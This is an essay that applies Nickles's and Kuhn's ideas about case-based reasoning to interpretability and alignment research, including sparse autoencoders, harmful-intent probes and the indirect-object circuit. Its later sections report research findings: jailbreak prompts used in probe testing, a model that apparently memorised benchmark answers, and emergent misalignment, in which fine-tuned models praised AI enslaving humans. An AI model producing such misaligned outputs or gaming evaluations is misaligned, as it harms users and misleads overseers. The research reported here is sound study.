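Nersessian, in *The cognitive basis of model-based reasoning in science*, notes that psychologists use "mental model" both for lasting knowledge and for something a person builds temporarily in working memory. People's understanding of a thermostat is an example of lasting knowledge. Some think of it as a valve, so they turn it up high to warm the house faster, while others know that it only switches the heating on and off at a set temperature. Nersessian's account concerns the temporary models people build while solving a problem. She assumes only that in some tasks people build a model of the situation and, if the situation involves change, run the model. She leaves open how they store the knowledge they build it from.

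A model of one thing can represent many others. For example, people who imagine a spring imagine a particular one, but they can reason about all springs by ignoring its length and number of coils. If they also ignore that it is a coil of metal, they can reason about everything that oscillates in the same way, including the tube. Nersessian calls this generic abstraction. She thinks scientists form new concepts by building models that satisfy constraints from several fields, then running and correcting them.

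One of her examples is James Clerk Maxwell's work on electromagnetism in the early 1860s. Michael Faraday had pictured magnetic force as lines like those that iron filings form around a magnet. The lines behave as if they were stretched tight along their length and repelled one another sideways. Maxwell looked for a mechanical medium that would behave the same way. A spinning mass of fluid widens around the middle and shortens along its axis, so he imagined space full of tiny vortices spinning around the lines of force.

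Running this model exposes a fault. If neighbouring vortices spin in the same direction, their surfaces move in opposite directions where they touch, and they rub. Engineers who want two gears to turn the same way put an idle wheel between them, so Maxwell put a layer of small rolling particles between the vortices. If the surface of one vortex moves at speed *u*₁ and that of its neighbour at *u*₂, the centre of a particle between them moves at

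(*u*₁ − *u*₂)/2

When both speeds are 10, the particle turns on the spot. When they are 10 and 6, it also travels at a speed of 2. Maxwell took this travel to be an electric current. A current then flows where the magnetic force changes from place to place in a certain way, which agrees with the known law connecting currents and magnetism.

The model also accounts for induction, in which starting a current in one wire produces a brief current in another. When the particles in the first wire begin to move, they set the nearest vortices spinning. The next row of vortices is still at rest, so the particles between the two rows are pushed on one side only and move in the opposite direction to the original current. Maxwell published a drawing of the vortices with instructions for imagining them in motion. He did not claim that the idle wheels existed in nature.

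The drawing is good evidence that Maxwell expected his readers to run the model in their heads. It is weaker evidence that he made his discoveries that way, since scientists usually write such accounts after solving the problem, as Nersessian says of thought experiments in general. There is experimental evidence that people do reason by running models. In one study she cites, from 1996, Daniel Schwartz and John Black asked people which way the last gear in a row would turn. At first people imagined each gear turning, but after several problems many noticed that every second gear turns the same way and stopped imagining them. When the problem changed, they tended to go back to imagining the gears. Models seem to have helped them most while a problem was new, and practice left them with a rule, which Kuhn would not have predicted.

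### Whether cases and models fit together

Nickles sees no conflict between reading Kuhn's scientists as case-based reasoners and as model-based reasoners, because we can take the cases to be models of Giere's type and mental models to be people's internal versions of them. He admits that this takes "a little stretching", since Giere writes about idealised systems and Kuhn about problems together with their solutions.

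The stretching matters for the tube. From a worked spring problem, the physicist learns to measure *x* from the resting position and to look for the extra force and ignore the rest, neither of which is in the definition of a simple harmonic oscillator. We lose much of what she copies from the case if we reduce it to the idealised system, but a case that keeps the solution is more than one of Giere's models. The readings are still compatible, because a case can contain a model and a record of how somebody applied it. CASEY, the program that diagnosed heart failure, stored cases like this, each with an explanation drawn from its causal model.

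Maxwell's vortices are a harder test, because Maxwell had no solved problem he could adapt as a whole. According to Nersessian, he had to construct his own analogy out of parts from fluid mechanics and machinery. Nickles allows for this, saying that case-based reasoning depends more on past experience than some model-based reasoning does, since we can think "at least badly" about things unlike anything we have experienced. He adds that the difference can't be large in normal science, where there is nearly always something similar to start from. This seems right for the tube, but Maxwell's problem was further from anything physicists had already solved.

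Nersessian's distinction between stored knowledge and temporary models suggests a simpler reason why the two readings are compatible. The physicist could store cases and build a model from them whenever she needs one. But then we couldn't tell from watching her run a model whether she built it from cases, a schema or something else.

### What "exemplar" covers

Nickles also doubts that Kuhn used "exemplar" for a single kind of thing, since the term covers both Johnny's swans and Huygens's pendulum. The swans help a child learn what a word applies to, while a solved pendulum problem helps a physicist find an answer and gives her a reason to accept it. Nickles thinks these are rather different functions, though he says the distinction blurs for theoretical terms. Students learn what "force" means largely by solving problems, so learning the concept is much the same as learning to solve the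 problems. Chen and colleagues report an argument by Andersen and Nersessian that family resemblance alone can't capture terms like this. We may therefore be able to infer little about how people learn mechanics from evidence about how they learn "swan".

Students and researchers may not use the same exemplars. Nickles can imagine struggling students holding on to the examples they worked through in class, but researchers at the frontier are more likely to use recent results from the technical literature, or whatever strikes them as similar. These are exemplars only in a looser sense.

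Nickles's most radical doubt is whether an expert who has acquired the similarity relation still needs stored exemplars for routine work, since she could easily reconstruct them. This is convincing for the weight on a spring, which a physicist can reconstruct by remembering one law. But that law, that the force is proportional to the displacement, is general knowledge of the sort Kuhn wanted exemplars to replace. If experts rebuild their examples from general principles, the argument supports Nickles's objection to the case-library picture but weakens Kuhn's position.

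Nickles says these considerations "strongly suggest" that human thinking is unlike the case-based programs of his day. Those programs kept explicit records, whereas people don't seem to store fixed snapshots. Nobody's understanding of how people adapt an old solution was detailed enough to write into a program, either. He still thinks that researchers model new problems on concrete earlier results, but he questions how much of this depends on a permanent store in each person's head.

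A community can have a store of cases even if its individual members don't. Kuhn's exemplars were public achievements, and Nickles suggests treating the expert community as a case-based system from which each individual's knowledge derives. The most literal case library physicists have may be their textbooks and journals, which contain thousands of solved problems, with indexes. A physicist who has forgotten a solution can look it up there.

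### Exemplars as practices

The philosopher Joseph Rouse, who also wrote a chapter for Nickles's 2002 collection, rejects the idea that exemplars are mainly things scientists represent in their heads. He thinks scientists use paradigms rather than believe them, and that accepting one is more like acquiring skills than accepting a statement. He compares a biologist's understanding of cells to a good mechanic's understanding of cars. Both can produce many true sentences if asked, but that is not the main purpose of their knowledge.

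On this view, the physicist has learned skills, such as choosing what to measure, setting up an equation and judging what she can ignore. Two physicists can share these skills while disagreeing about why they work. Rouse's examples of scientific change are often changes of technique. In the 1940s and 1950s, electron microscopes and ultracentrifuges, which separate the parts of cells by spinning them, let biologists go beyond classifying those parts and ask what they do. A list of the biologists' beliefs would leave out much of this change.

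Nickles agrees that skills are often the better interpretation. Students do the problems at the end of a chapter to improve their problem solving, not to memorise little pictures of reality. Bird makes a related point about habit. A pianist at first has to think about where to put her fingers but later plays fluently. In the same way, Bird says, it becomes second nature for a student who practises applying a theory to see quickly which problems it fits.

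Rouse's view explains why people could not build a laser just by reading about one. It is less useful for choosing among cases, schemas and models, because a skill must depend on something that lasts from one use to the next, and the view doesn't specify what that is. The physicist could be skilled at setting up equations because she remembers many examples, or because practice has given her a good schema. Psychologists still have to find out how she retains the skill that Rouse describes.

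### What people remember

William Brewer, a psychologist whose work Nickles draws on, studied how schemas affect memory. In an experiment he published with James Treyens in 1981, people waited briefly in a graduate student's office and later wrote down what they had seen there. The room had no books, but nearly a third of the people remembered seeing some, evidently because such offices usually contain them.

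Scientists make similar mistakes about published research. Vicente and Brewer's 1993 paper deals with errors in how psychologists cite Adriaan de Groot's study of chess players. De Groot showed people positions from real games for a few seconds and found that masters could reproduce them far better than weaker players. Many later writers also credited him with showing that the masters' advantage disappears when the pieces are placed at random, but that result is well known from an experiment that William Chase and Herbert Simon published in 1973, almost thirty years after de Groot's work. Someone could easily misremember this, because the random boards complete the argument by ruling out the possibility that masters simply have better memories.

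A citation error alone can't prove that memory is at fault, since writers also copy mistakes from one another. But the pattern fits Nickles's view that scientists reconstruct past results in light of what they now believe. Scientists could still store cases, just not as exact copies. For example, a psychologist who credits de Groot with an experiment he never published may still remember the chessboards and the masters correctly.

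The chess experiments suggest that experts store a great deal. After seeing a real position for five seconds, Chase and Simon's master could put back about sixteen pieces and their beginner about four. Simon and Kevin Gilmartin estimated in 1973 that a master knows between 10,000 and 100,000 patterns. These are small groups of pieces, not whole games, so they are more like parts of cases than like Kuhn's exemplars. Still, such large numbers make it harder to argue that an expert wouldn't burden her mind with thousands of examples. Fernand Gobet and Simon found in 1996 that masters keep a small advantage even on random boards, so the contrast between real and random positions is less absolute than it first seemed.

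### Stored examples and averages

The most direct way psychologists have tested whether people store cases or abstractions is by teaching them new categories. In 1968 Michael Posner and Steven Keele made several patterns of dots, distorted each in various ways, and trained people to sort the distorted versions. Afterwards, people sorted the original patterns, which they had never seen, about as well as the ones they had practised on. This looks like evidence that they had abstracted an average, or prototype, from the examples.

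It could also happen if they had stored only the examples. Suppose each member of a category has four features, each present (1) or absent (0). Someone stores the four members 1110, 1101, 1011 and 0111 and never sees the prototype, 1111. She judges an item by adding up its similarity to each stored member. Similarity is 1 for a perfect match, and each feature that differs multiplies it by *m*, a number between 0 and 1. The prototype differs from every stored member in one feature, so its total is 4*m*. A stored member matches itself perfectly and differs from each of the other three in two features, so its total is 1 + 3*m*².

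The prototype scores higher than the stored member whenever *m* is between 1/3 and 1. If *m* = 0.5, for example, the prototype scores 2 and the stored member 1.75, so the item she has never seen looks like the better member. If *m* = 0.2, the stored member scores higher, at 1.12 to 0.8. People can therefore recognise a prototype easily without having stored one.

The multiplication rule comes from Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer, who used it in 1978 to show that the two theories sometimes make different predictions. They designed categories in which one item was closer to the prototype but another had closer matches among the category's individual members. People found the second item easier to learn, as the theory of stored examples predicts. In a 1990 paper that Nickles cites, Lawrence Barsalou argued that behavioural evidence may never fully distinguish the two theories, because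 a flexible enough version of either can make the same predictions as the other.

Later studies suggest that people use both prototypes and stored examples. In 1998 David Smith and John Paul Minda found that a prototype model fitted people's early learning better in several experiments, while a model with stored examples did better after long practice on small categories. This is roughly the reverse of Nickles's suggestion that students hold on to particular examples and experts leave them behind. But the participants had few enough items to memorise them all, and a physicist can't memorise every oscillator. In 2020 Caitlin Bowman and colleagues scanned people's brains while they used a newly learned category and found signs of both types of memory in different regions.

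In 2018 Robert Nosofsky and colleagues taught beginners to classify photographs of rocks into real geological types. A model that stored every training photograph gave a good overall account of how the beginners classified new ones. The closest evidence about experts comes from medicine. In 1991 Lee Brooks, Geoffrey Norman and Scott Allen found that doctors with years of training diagnosed a skin condition more accurately if they had recently seen a single similar-looking example of it. The effect was still present after two weeks.

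That result counts against the idea that experts stop using particular cases once they have a trained sense of similarity. But it doesn't revive the view that experts search a library of cases as a program does, since an old case can influence a doctor who doesn't retrieve a full record of it or even remember it. The doctors only had to name a condition, whereas a physicist has to construct a solution, so the experiment bears more on Kuhn's example of learning to recognize swans than on his example of solving pendulum problems.

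## Reusing solved problems in interpretability research

Researchers in a young field have few solved problems to learn from, while doctors can draw on thousands of diagnosed cases. A single solved problem can therefore influence what many researchers in the field do next. This happened in interpretability, a part of AI alignment, which is the effort to get AI systems to do what people intend. Interpretability researchers study how a neural network produces its answers from the numbers inside it. They hope this will let them notice, for instance, that a model is deceiving its users even when its answers look harmless.

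Nickles did not write about interpretability research, so applying his case-based reading to it goes beyond his claims. Other writers have applied Kuhn to the field, but with different interests. Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, uses Kuhn's stages of normal science and crisis to tell the field's history. By "paradigm" he means a field's concepts, methods and standards, which is close to Kuhn's wide sense. *Mech interp lacks good paradigms* assesses the field's paradigms by how many cases they cover and how well they support later work. *Propaganda is all you need* (2024) comes closest to Kuhn's acquired similarity relation when it compares Kuhn's experimental computer program with the way modern AI systems learn from labelled examples.

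### Two features in one number

At each step, a neural network computes a list of numbers called activations. Researchers want to know which properties of the input, or "features", these numbers represent. Many artificial neurons respond to several unrelated features, which makes them harder to interpret than if each responded to only one, such as the text being in French. One explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap.

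Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks really do this. They made up the data themselves, so they knew what the features were. Each feature is a number *x* that is zero with some fixed probability and otherwise lies anywhere between 0 and 1. The network squeezes *n* features into *m* numbers, *h*, and then tries to recover them:

*h* = *Wx*

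*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

*W* is a table of weights that the network learns, *W*ᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped, and *b* is a learned correction. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

The smallest interesting case has two features and one number to store them in. Suppose the weights are 1 and −1 and the correction is zero. Then *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, and the network recovers the features as ReLU(*h*) and ReLU(−*h*). If the features are 0.8 and 0, *h* is 0.8 and the network recovers both exactly. If they are 0 and 0.5, *h* is −0.5 and the network again recovers both. But if they are 0.8 and 0.5, *h* is 0.3 and the network outputs 0.3 and 0, both of which are wrong.

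Sharing works as long as the features rarely occur together. If each is present with probability *p*, the average squared error from sharing is *p*²/3. If the network instead stores only the first feature and always outputs the average value of the second, the error is *p*/3 − *p*²/4. Sharing therefore has the lower error whenever *p* is below 4/7. For example, when each feature is present a tenth of the time, sharing gives an error of 0.003 and storing one gives 0.031. When both are always present, the errors are 0.333 and 0.083.

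Elhage and colleagues trained a network with five features of unequal importance and two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five in a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength also produces a false reading of about 0.31 for each of its neighbours. The network can remove readings this small with a negative correction.

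Researchers from Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced several of the experiments, and their comments appeared with the paper. The two from OpenAI said the experiments were surprisingly easy to reproduce. The toy model had one of the qualities Kuhn expected of an exemplar, since other people could work with it.

Elhage and colleagues stated, though, that their toy model assumed features that are usually absent, outnumber the neurons, and differ in importance. They expected superposition to occur in real networks but thought the pentagons and other shapes might be peculiar to the toy model. In general, they found it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks."

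### From the toy to sparse autoencoders

If a large language model also overlaps its features, researchers have to separate them before reading them. Elhage and colleagues suggested training models without superposition, looking for the features after training, or combining the two. They noted that the second approach was a fairly standard problem in sparse coding, a technique for describing data with a few items from a large dictionary. Neuroscientists had used sparse coding since the 1990s to study how the brain represents images. Sharkey thinks interpretability took most of its concepts and methods from computational neuroscience, which fits Nickles's view that new traditions form when older ones split or combine.

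The resulting tool was the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It expands a list of activations *a* into a much longer list *f*, whose entries researchers call latents, and then rebuilds the activations from the latents:

*f* = ReLU(*W*₁*a* + *b*₁)

*â* = *W*₂*f* + *b*₂

In the basic version, training makes the following total as small as possible:

|*a* − *â*|² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

The first part penalises bad reconstruction and the second penalises the use of latents, so only a few are active at once. The number λ sets the balance between them. If this works, each latent corresponds to one feature.

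In the two-feature toy model, a good SAE would turn the stored number *h* back into ReLU(*h*) and ReLU(−*h*). This works when one feature is present. But when the features are 0.8 and 0.5, the SAE receives only 0.3, the same input it would receive if they were 0.3 and 0. The method therefore depends heavily on features being rare.

In Kuhn's terms, researchers saw a language model's activations as like the compressed layer of the toy model. They adapted the solution by reversing the task. Elhage and colleagues knew the features and watched the network compress them, whereas anyone who trains a sparse autoencoder starts with the compressed activations and has to guess the features. Researchers therefore can't check whether a direction matches a real feature the way they could in the toy model, because nobody has a list of a language model's real features.

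Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that researchers had used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on models with billions of parameters by mid-2024. Many latents seemed to match recognisable concepts, but others behaved strangely. A latent for a broad concept might fail to activate on examples that a narrower latent covered instead, which researchers call absorption. A larger SAE might split one latent into several. Training the same SAE again from a different random start could produce different latents. None of this should happen if an SAE simply uncovers a fixed set of features.

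The original reasoning also had a gap. Researchers suspected superposition because they had seen neurons respond to unrelated things. But *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which accepts the superposition hypothesis, cites work showing that such neurons can also result from noise or from the way a network is trained. Some of them may therefore have nothing to do with a shortage of dimensions.

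Other researchers now treat the move from a toy model to a practical tool as an exemplar. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) names it as the inspiration for a new research programme, but warns that the concept of a feature used in the toy model may break down in more realistic settings. Nickles recommended that philosophers use historical episodes in much the same way. How good an exemplar this episode is depends on how well SAEs turned out.

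### DeepMind's test

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reported on whether SAEs were useful for a practical task. The team had put a lot of work into SAEs but had no true list of features to check the SAEs against. They reasoned that if SAEs were a real advance, they should help with something people already wanted to do. They chose the task of detecting when a user asks a chatbot for help with something harmful.

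The usual tool for detecting harmful intent is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. A high total suggests harmful intent. Researchers find the weights by training the probe on labelled prompts. Smith and colleagues compared linear probes with probes that could use only a few SAE latents. They expected the linear probe to do at least as well on familiar kinds of prompt, but they expected the SAE probe to do better on unfamiliar kinds, because relying on a few meaningful latents should make it less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

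They used 4,046 prompts for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 from other sources as the unfamiliar set. They added jailbreaks (text that gets a model to ignore its safety training) to some harmful prompts. They also made harmless prompts that looked harmful, for example by asking only how many words a dangerous request contained. The unfamiliar set had different jailbreaks and disguises from the training set. The model was a nine-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2.

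The linear probe scored a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one with probability 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. A probe with a single SAE latent could not fit the training data. A probe with about twenty latents fitted the training data and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar set, where the team had expected it to beat the linear probe. Training the SAEs further on chatbot conversations closed only about half of the gap.

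The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations. It performed worse than a probe trained on the original activations, by 0.0018 on familiar test prompts and 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The SAE had evidently lost some information that helps a probe mainly on unfamiliar prompts.

Smith and colleagues treated harmful intent as similar to the concepts SAEs seemed to capture, and they adapted the method by retraining the SAEs and building a small classifier on the latents. As in case-based programs, the trouble came in the adaptation. They assumed that harmful intent is a simple combination of a few basic concepts, each with its own latent or small group of latents. Harmful intent may not be such a combination, or it may be one but the SAEs missed some of the concepts or learned them badly. The latents may also have represented accidental patterns as well as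 they represented real ones, in which case nothing would have led a sparse probe to favor the real ones. The team guessed that several of these explanations were partly right but could not separate them.

SAEs did help the team in one way, by exposing a flaw in their data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the latents that best separated the two sets of prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and the team realised that only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and similar differences from the data. This made the comparison a little unfair to SAEs, because the linear probe would probably have learned the same accidental patterns.

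Smith and colleagues said that one disappointing task would not have been a good reason to change direction, but other groups were getting similar results. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, pointed out that earlier successes had each come from examining a single example in detail, with comparisons of varying rigour. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they admit that they were misled several times by promising results, and that the advantage disappeared when they looked harder for a good simple method to compare. Researchers who learn from past successes need to know which other methods would also have worked, and a single worked example doesn't usually include that.

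DeepMind's team gave SAE research a lower priority and turned to other projects. It said it didn't think SAEs were useless, and it kept them as one tool among several. Nickles would call a decision like this heuristic appraisal, since it concerns what to work on next.

### Sparse autoencoders in 2026

The DeepMind results left open whether language models lack the kind of feature SAEs are designed to find or whether SAEs are bad at finding it. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) went back to artificial data in which they knew the true features. Their SAEs recovered only 9 per cent of these features. In the paper's conference version, three of the four leading designs recovered between 7 and 9 per cent, although they accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations.

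The data was built from a set list of features, so the lack of such a list can't explain this failure, and at least part of the fault lies in the recovery method. The result also means that good reconstruction is weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features, even though SAEs are trained mostly for reconstruction. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues had already suspected that reconstruction was a poor guide to performance on the tasks people care about.

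In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that SAEs are weaker when a researcher already knows which concept to look for, but especially powerful for discovering concepts nobody thought to look for. This fits DeepMind's experience, in which a linear probe did better on harmful intent, a known concept, while an SAE exposed the unexpected question marks. However, Smith and colleagues noted that Kantamneni's group had found similar flaws in data more simply, by reading the texts that a linear probe responded to most strongly. The advantage in discovery is plausible, but it needs to be tested with the same hard comparisons that the earlier claims failed.

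Sharkey believes that DeepMind's report pushed this phase of interpretability into crisis in 2025. He wants researchers to divide up a network's weights instead of its activations. His own team works on this, and he concedes that the method is not yet robust or able to handle large models. Barez and colleagues still list superposition among the field's core hypotheses. So the toy result stands, and researchers still use SAEs, but they have less reason to expect an SAE to list all of a model's concepts.

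Some people object to judging interpretability by practical tasks at all. According to *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, if researchers must always beat simple methods that make no attempt at understanding, only work that raises the score will survive. This worry is fair for the toy model, since researchers learned something from it even though it had no practical use. It is less persuasive for SAEs, because many people hoped to use them as safety tools.

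### A circuit as an answer key

Researchers can also reuse a solved problem by checking new methods against its solution. Their favourite is from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied the language model GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object of "gave".

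GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, components that move information from one position in the text to another. Wang and colleagues identified a "circuit" of 26 heads, in seven classes, that is mostly responsible for the model's choice of name. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. Others use this to direct attention away from John, and a class called name movers then copies the remaining name to the output.

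A model gives each possible next word a score, called a logit. To find the heads, they measured how far Mary's score exceeded John's, which was 3.56 on average. They then replaced part of a head's influence with what the head would have contributed for a sentence with three unrelated names. If the gap shrank a lot, the head mattered.

Wang and colleagues also reused earlier solutions. Other researchers had already described induction heads, which use a word's previous appearance to help predict what follows it. Wang's group recognised heads of this type in the circuit by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random words. In this circuit, however, the heads passed on the position of the first "John". The earlier case helped the researchers identify the heads, but would have misled them if they had relied on it to explain what the heads did here.

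The solution is impressive but incomplete. When the researchers knocked out everything outside the circuit, the gap between the names was still 87 per cent of its full size. But when they knocked out all the name movers, the gap fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over. They called these heads backup name movers and included eight of them in the circuit. They also removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model to see whether the two still behaved alike. In the worst cases they found, the results differed by 3.09, almost as much as the original gap. A smaller circuit without the backup heads did about as well as the full circuit on the 87 per cent test, so that test cannot be used to judge how complete a circuit is.

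Wang and colleagues didn't examine the model's other main components, the MLPs, either. The model could not do the task without them, but it still could when the researchers removed any single MLP after the first.

Researchers still use the circuit as a standard. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives the existing literature as one reason for choosing the task, since new findings can be compared with it. The task is also easy to score, and researchers can vary the names and places at will. Researchers who choose problems because they resemble this one will tend to choose problems with short, checkable answers, which may not resemble the behaviour that worries people about advanced AI.

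*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) examined what can go wrong, using an automated researcher built on the language model Claude Opus 4.1. The automated researcher received a list of the components in a circuit and had to run its own experiments to find out what each one did. Another model, GPT-5, judged whether its descriptions matched the published ones. Across six published analyses, including that of the indirect-object circuit, the automated researcher seemed competitive with the human experts.

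Agreement with the experts turned out to be weaker evidence of ability than it seemed. A simpler system, which read a fixed set of results once and ran no experiments of its own, did about as well. Claude had apparently memorised the published answer to at least one of the tasks and could guess others from superficial clues, so a correct answer didn't show that it could solve the problem.

Disagreement with earlier researchers was also ambiguous, because their labels could be doubtful. They had called one head, in a different model that does the same task, a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the word just before. The automated researcher was marked wrong for doubting this label. But when Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary passages, the head gave most of its attention to the previous word in only 42 per cent of them.

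Kuhn said that in normal science a failure to get the expected result counts against the scientist. People who use a published circuit as an answer key for a new method likewise count any mismatch against the method. This is reasonable when the old solution is as secure as Newton's law was in 1750, but the indirect-object circuit has never been that secure.

An incomplete key can reverse a ranking, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model uses 30 heads for a task and the published circuit, which serves as the key, lists 26 of them. Method A finds 25 of the listed heads and nothing else. Method B finds the same 25 and three of the four that the original researchers missed. A scores 100 per cent for precision because every head it found is in the key. B scores 89 per cent (25 out of 28), even though all 28 of its heads are correct and it found three more than A.

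The answer key also depends on the measure. Suppose a head raises the scores of both "Mary" and "John" by two points because it has detected that a name should come next. The difference between the scores doesn't change, so the head looks irrelevant by that measure, though the model would be less likely to output "Mary" without it. Wang and colleagues mostly explain how GPT-2 small chooses between two names. A method that correctly explained why the model predicts a name at all could still score poorly when compared with their explanation.

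Even the model's basic success rate depends on how success is defined. Wang and colleagues found that the model gave Mary a higher probability than John 99.3 per cent of the time, but the right name's probability averaged only 49 per cent. *Reading Task Failure* reports an accuracy of roughly 80 per cent, presumably because it counts only cases where the model ranks the right name above all other words.

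Haklay and colleagues propose a check that needs no published answer. If two components do the same job, swapping them should not change the model's behaviour much. They don't claim this solves every problem they found. Researchers can also test an explanation's predictions. Since the circuit works by detecting repeated names, Wang and colleagues guessed that mentioning Mary twice would cause errors. The model ranked the wrong name higher 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. An extra mention of John had no such effect. Wang and colleagues admit that somebody could have found these sentences without knowing the circuit, but a wrong account of it would probably have failed the test.

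### What newcomers practise on

Both solved problems have become exercises. ARENA, a London course that trains people for technical alignment work, publishes its teaching material online. Students build toy models of superposition, train SAEs and retrace the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. They fill in missing code, run tests to check each piece, and can compare their work with a reference solution. Barez and colleagues also published notebooks of worked examples with their survey. On the personal blog *Mech Interp*, a beginner plans to rerun the toy experiments because they seem like a natural introduction to SAEs.

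This is close to how Kuhn said physicists learn. A student who has trained the toy network herself understands "superposition" in a way its definition hardly conveys, and she learns of her mistakes from the tests as promptly as Johnny learned from his father of his mistakes about the geese. Newcomers who have done the same exercises can also discuss a new problem with one another by comparing it to those exercises.

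The students Kuhn described practised on solutions their teachers regarded as settled, but the interpretability exercises come from research only a few years old, and some of it is in dispute. Callum McDougall, who wrote much of ARENA's interpretability material, also co-authored DeepMind's negative results. A course like this can teach a method and its failures together, which Kuhn thought science textbooks rarely do.

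It is unknown whether the exercises change which problems students see as alike. Finishing one shows that a student can apply a method when told which one to use, and Kindi's point about textbook problems applies here too. A sorting experiment like the one Chi and colleagues ran with physicists would be more informative. Researchers could ask people to sort interpretability problems before and after the course, give the same task to programmers who never took it, and see whether the graduates group the problems by mechanism. They should include some problems where the familiar method fails, because recognising those is part of the skill.

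### Storing the conditions with the solution

A case-based program that stored only its answers would soon apply them to problems they don't fit. The program CHEF recorded the situations in which its recipes had failed, and interpretability researchers could similarly record the conditions under which a solution worked.

| Solved problem | Conditions of the original result | Check before reusing it |
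|---|---|---|
| Toy model of superposition | Known, independent features that are usually absent | Do the new network's features behave like this? |
| SAE probe for harmful intent | Did well only on prompts like those in training | Does a linear probe do better on unfamiliar prompts? |
| Indirect-object circuit | GPT-2 small, 15 sentence templates, attention heads only, scored by the gap between two names | Does the new method cover the same components and use the same measure? |

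Such a record can't include conditions that nobody has noticed. DeepMind's team knew that some assumption about harmful intent had failed but not which one. A list of the assumptions that might have failed would still help the next team, particularly if that team is working on a different concept and can check them one at a time.

Elhage and colleagues and Wang and colleagues wrote down most of their conditions, but people who reuse the results tend to leave out these caveats, much as physics textbooks took Planck's formula without his reasoning. Haklay and colleagues list the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small as 18 heads in six groups. The original had 26 heads in seven groups, and the eight missing ones are the backup heads. There may be a good reason to leave them out, but a benchmark based on the shorter list would penalize a new method for finding them, even though they were one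 of the original paper's most surprising discoveries. A benchmark built on the circuit should include the measure used, the list of components examined and the known gaps in the same file as the answers.

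## Reusing demonstrated failures in alignment research

DeepMind's probe for harmful intent is worth remembering because it failed, but Kuhn's account has no obvious place for such a case. Nickles complains that the exemplars in *Structure* are all achievements. He thinks Popper's claim that scientists learn from their mistakes is incomplete, and so is Kuhn's implicit claim that they learn from their successes.

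Nickles cites Kolodner's textbook on case-based reasoning, which also includes negative cases, "war stories" about what to avoid. Kuhn's example of Johnny at the zoo depends on negative cases too, because Johnny learns what a swan is partly by being told that a goose isn't one. Kuhn later allowed for this with "contrast sets", groups of categories that people learn by telling them apart. In a note, Nickles mentions Henry Petroski, an engineer who wrote several books about failure and wanted engineering students to learn from a case library of past failures.

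The history of suspension bridges shows what such a library could do. In 1854 wind destroyed a bridge over the Ohio River at Wheeling. John Roebling, who later designed the Brooklyn Bridge, studied collapses like this one and gave his own bridges stiff decks and extra stays. Over the following decades, designers modelled new bridges on ones that had stood, but made the decks lighter and narrower. In 1940 a moderate wind tore apart the Tacoma Narrows Bridge four months after it opened. Its designers had copied bridges too stiff or heavy for the wind to matter much, so they could not learn from those bridges how a more slender deck would behave.

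The Wheeling collapse was a demonstrated failure, and it gave engineers a problem to solve. When people can reproduce a failure, they can also use it to test proposed solutions. Once a failure has been solved, they also have a remedy and evidence that it works. Alignment researchers have many demonstrated failures but few solved ones. They often produce the failures in model organisms, which are AI models that they deliberately give an undesirable property so that they can study it. The term comes from biology, where fruit flies and mice serve a similar purpose.

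### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported a failure that had surprised them, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model a little further, on 6,000 examples. Each example paired a request for code with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. The researchers then asked the model about subjects other than code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Some praised the idea of AI enslaving people, for instance. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. On a larger set of questions fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6 per cent.

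According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and the open coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. The educational comparison is more interesting because the answers contain the same kind of flawed code and only the apparent reason for writing it differs.

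The open model was hard to study because it often gave incoherent answers after the training. In June 2025 Edward Turner and colleagues replaced the code in the training data with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. Their models gave misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time, and 99 per cent of their answers were coherent, compared with 67 per cent for the earlier model. They also produced the effect in a model with half a billion parameters, compared with 32 billion for the earlier open model.

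They could also produce it with a very small change to a model. Fine-tuning adds a table of corrections to a table of weights. In the simplest version, the corrections are

Δ*W* = *b a*ᵀ

where *b* is one column of numbers and *a*ᵀ one row, so each correction is a number from the column times a number from the row. A weight table with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns has 25 million entries, but 10,000 numbers are enough to specify all the corrections. Researchers who want to find out what changed inside the model have much less to search.

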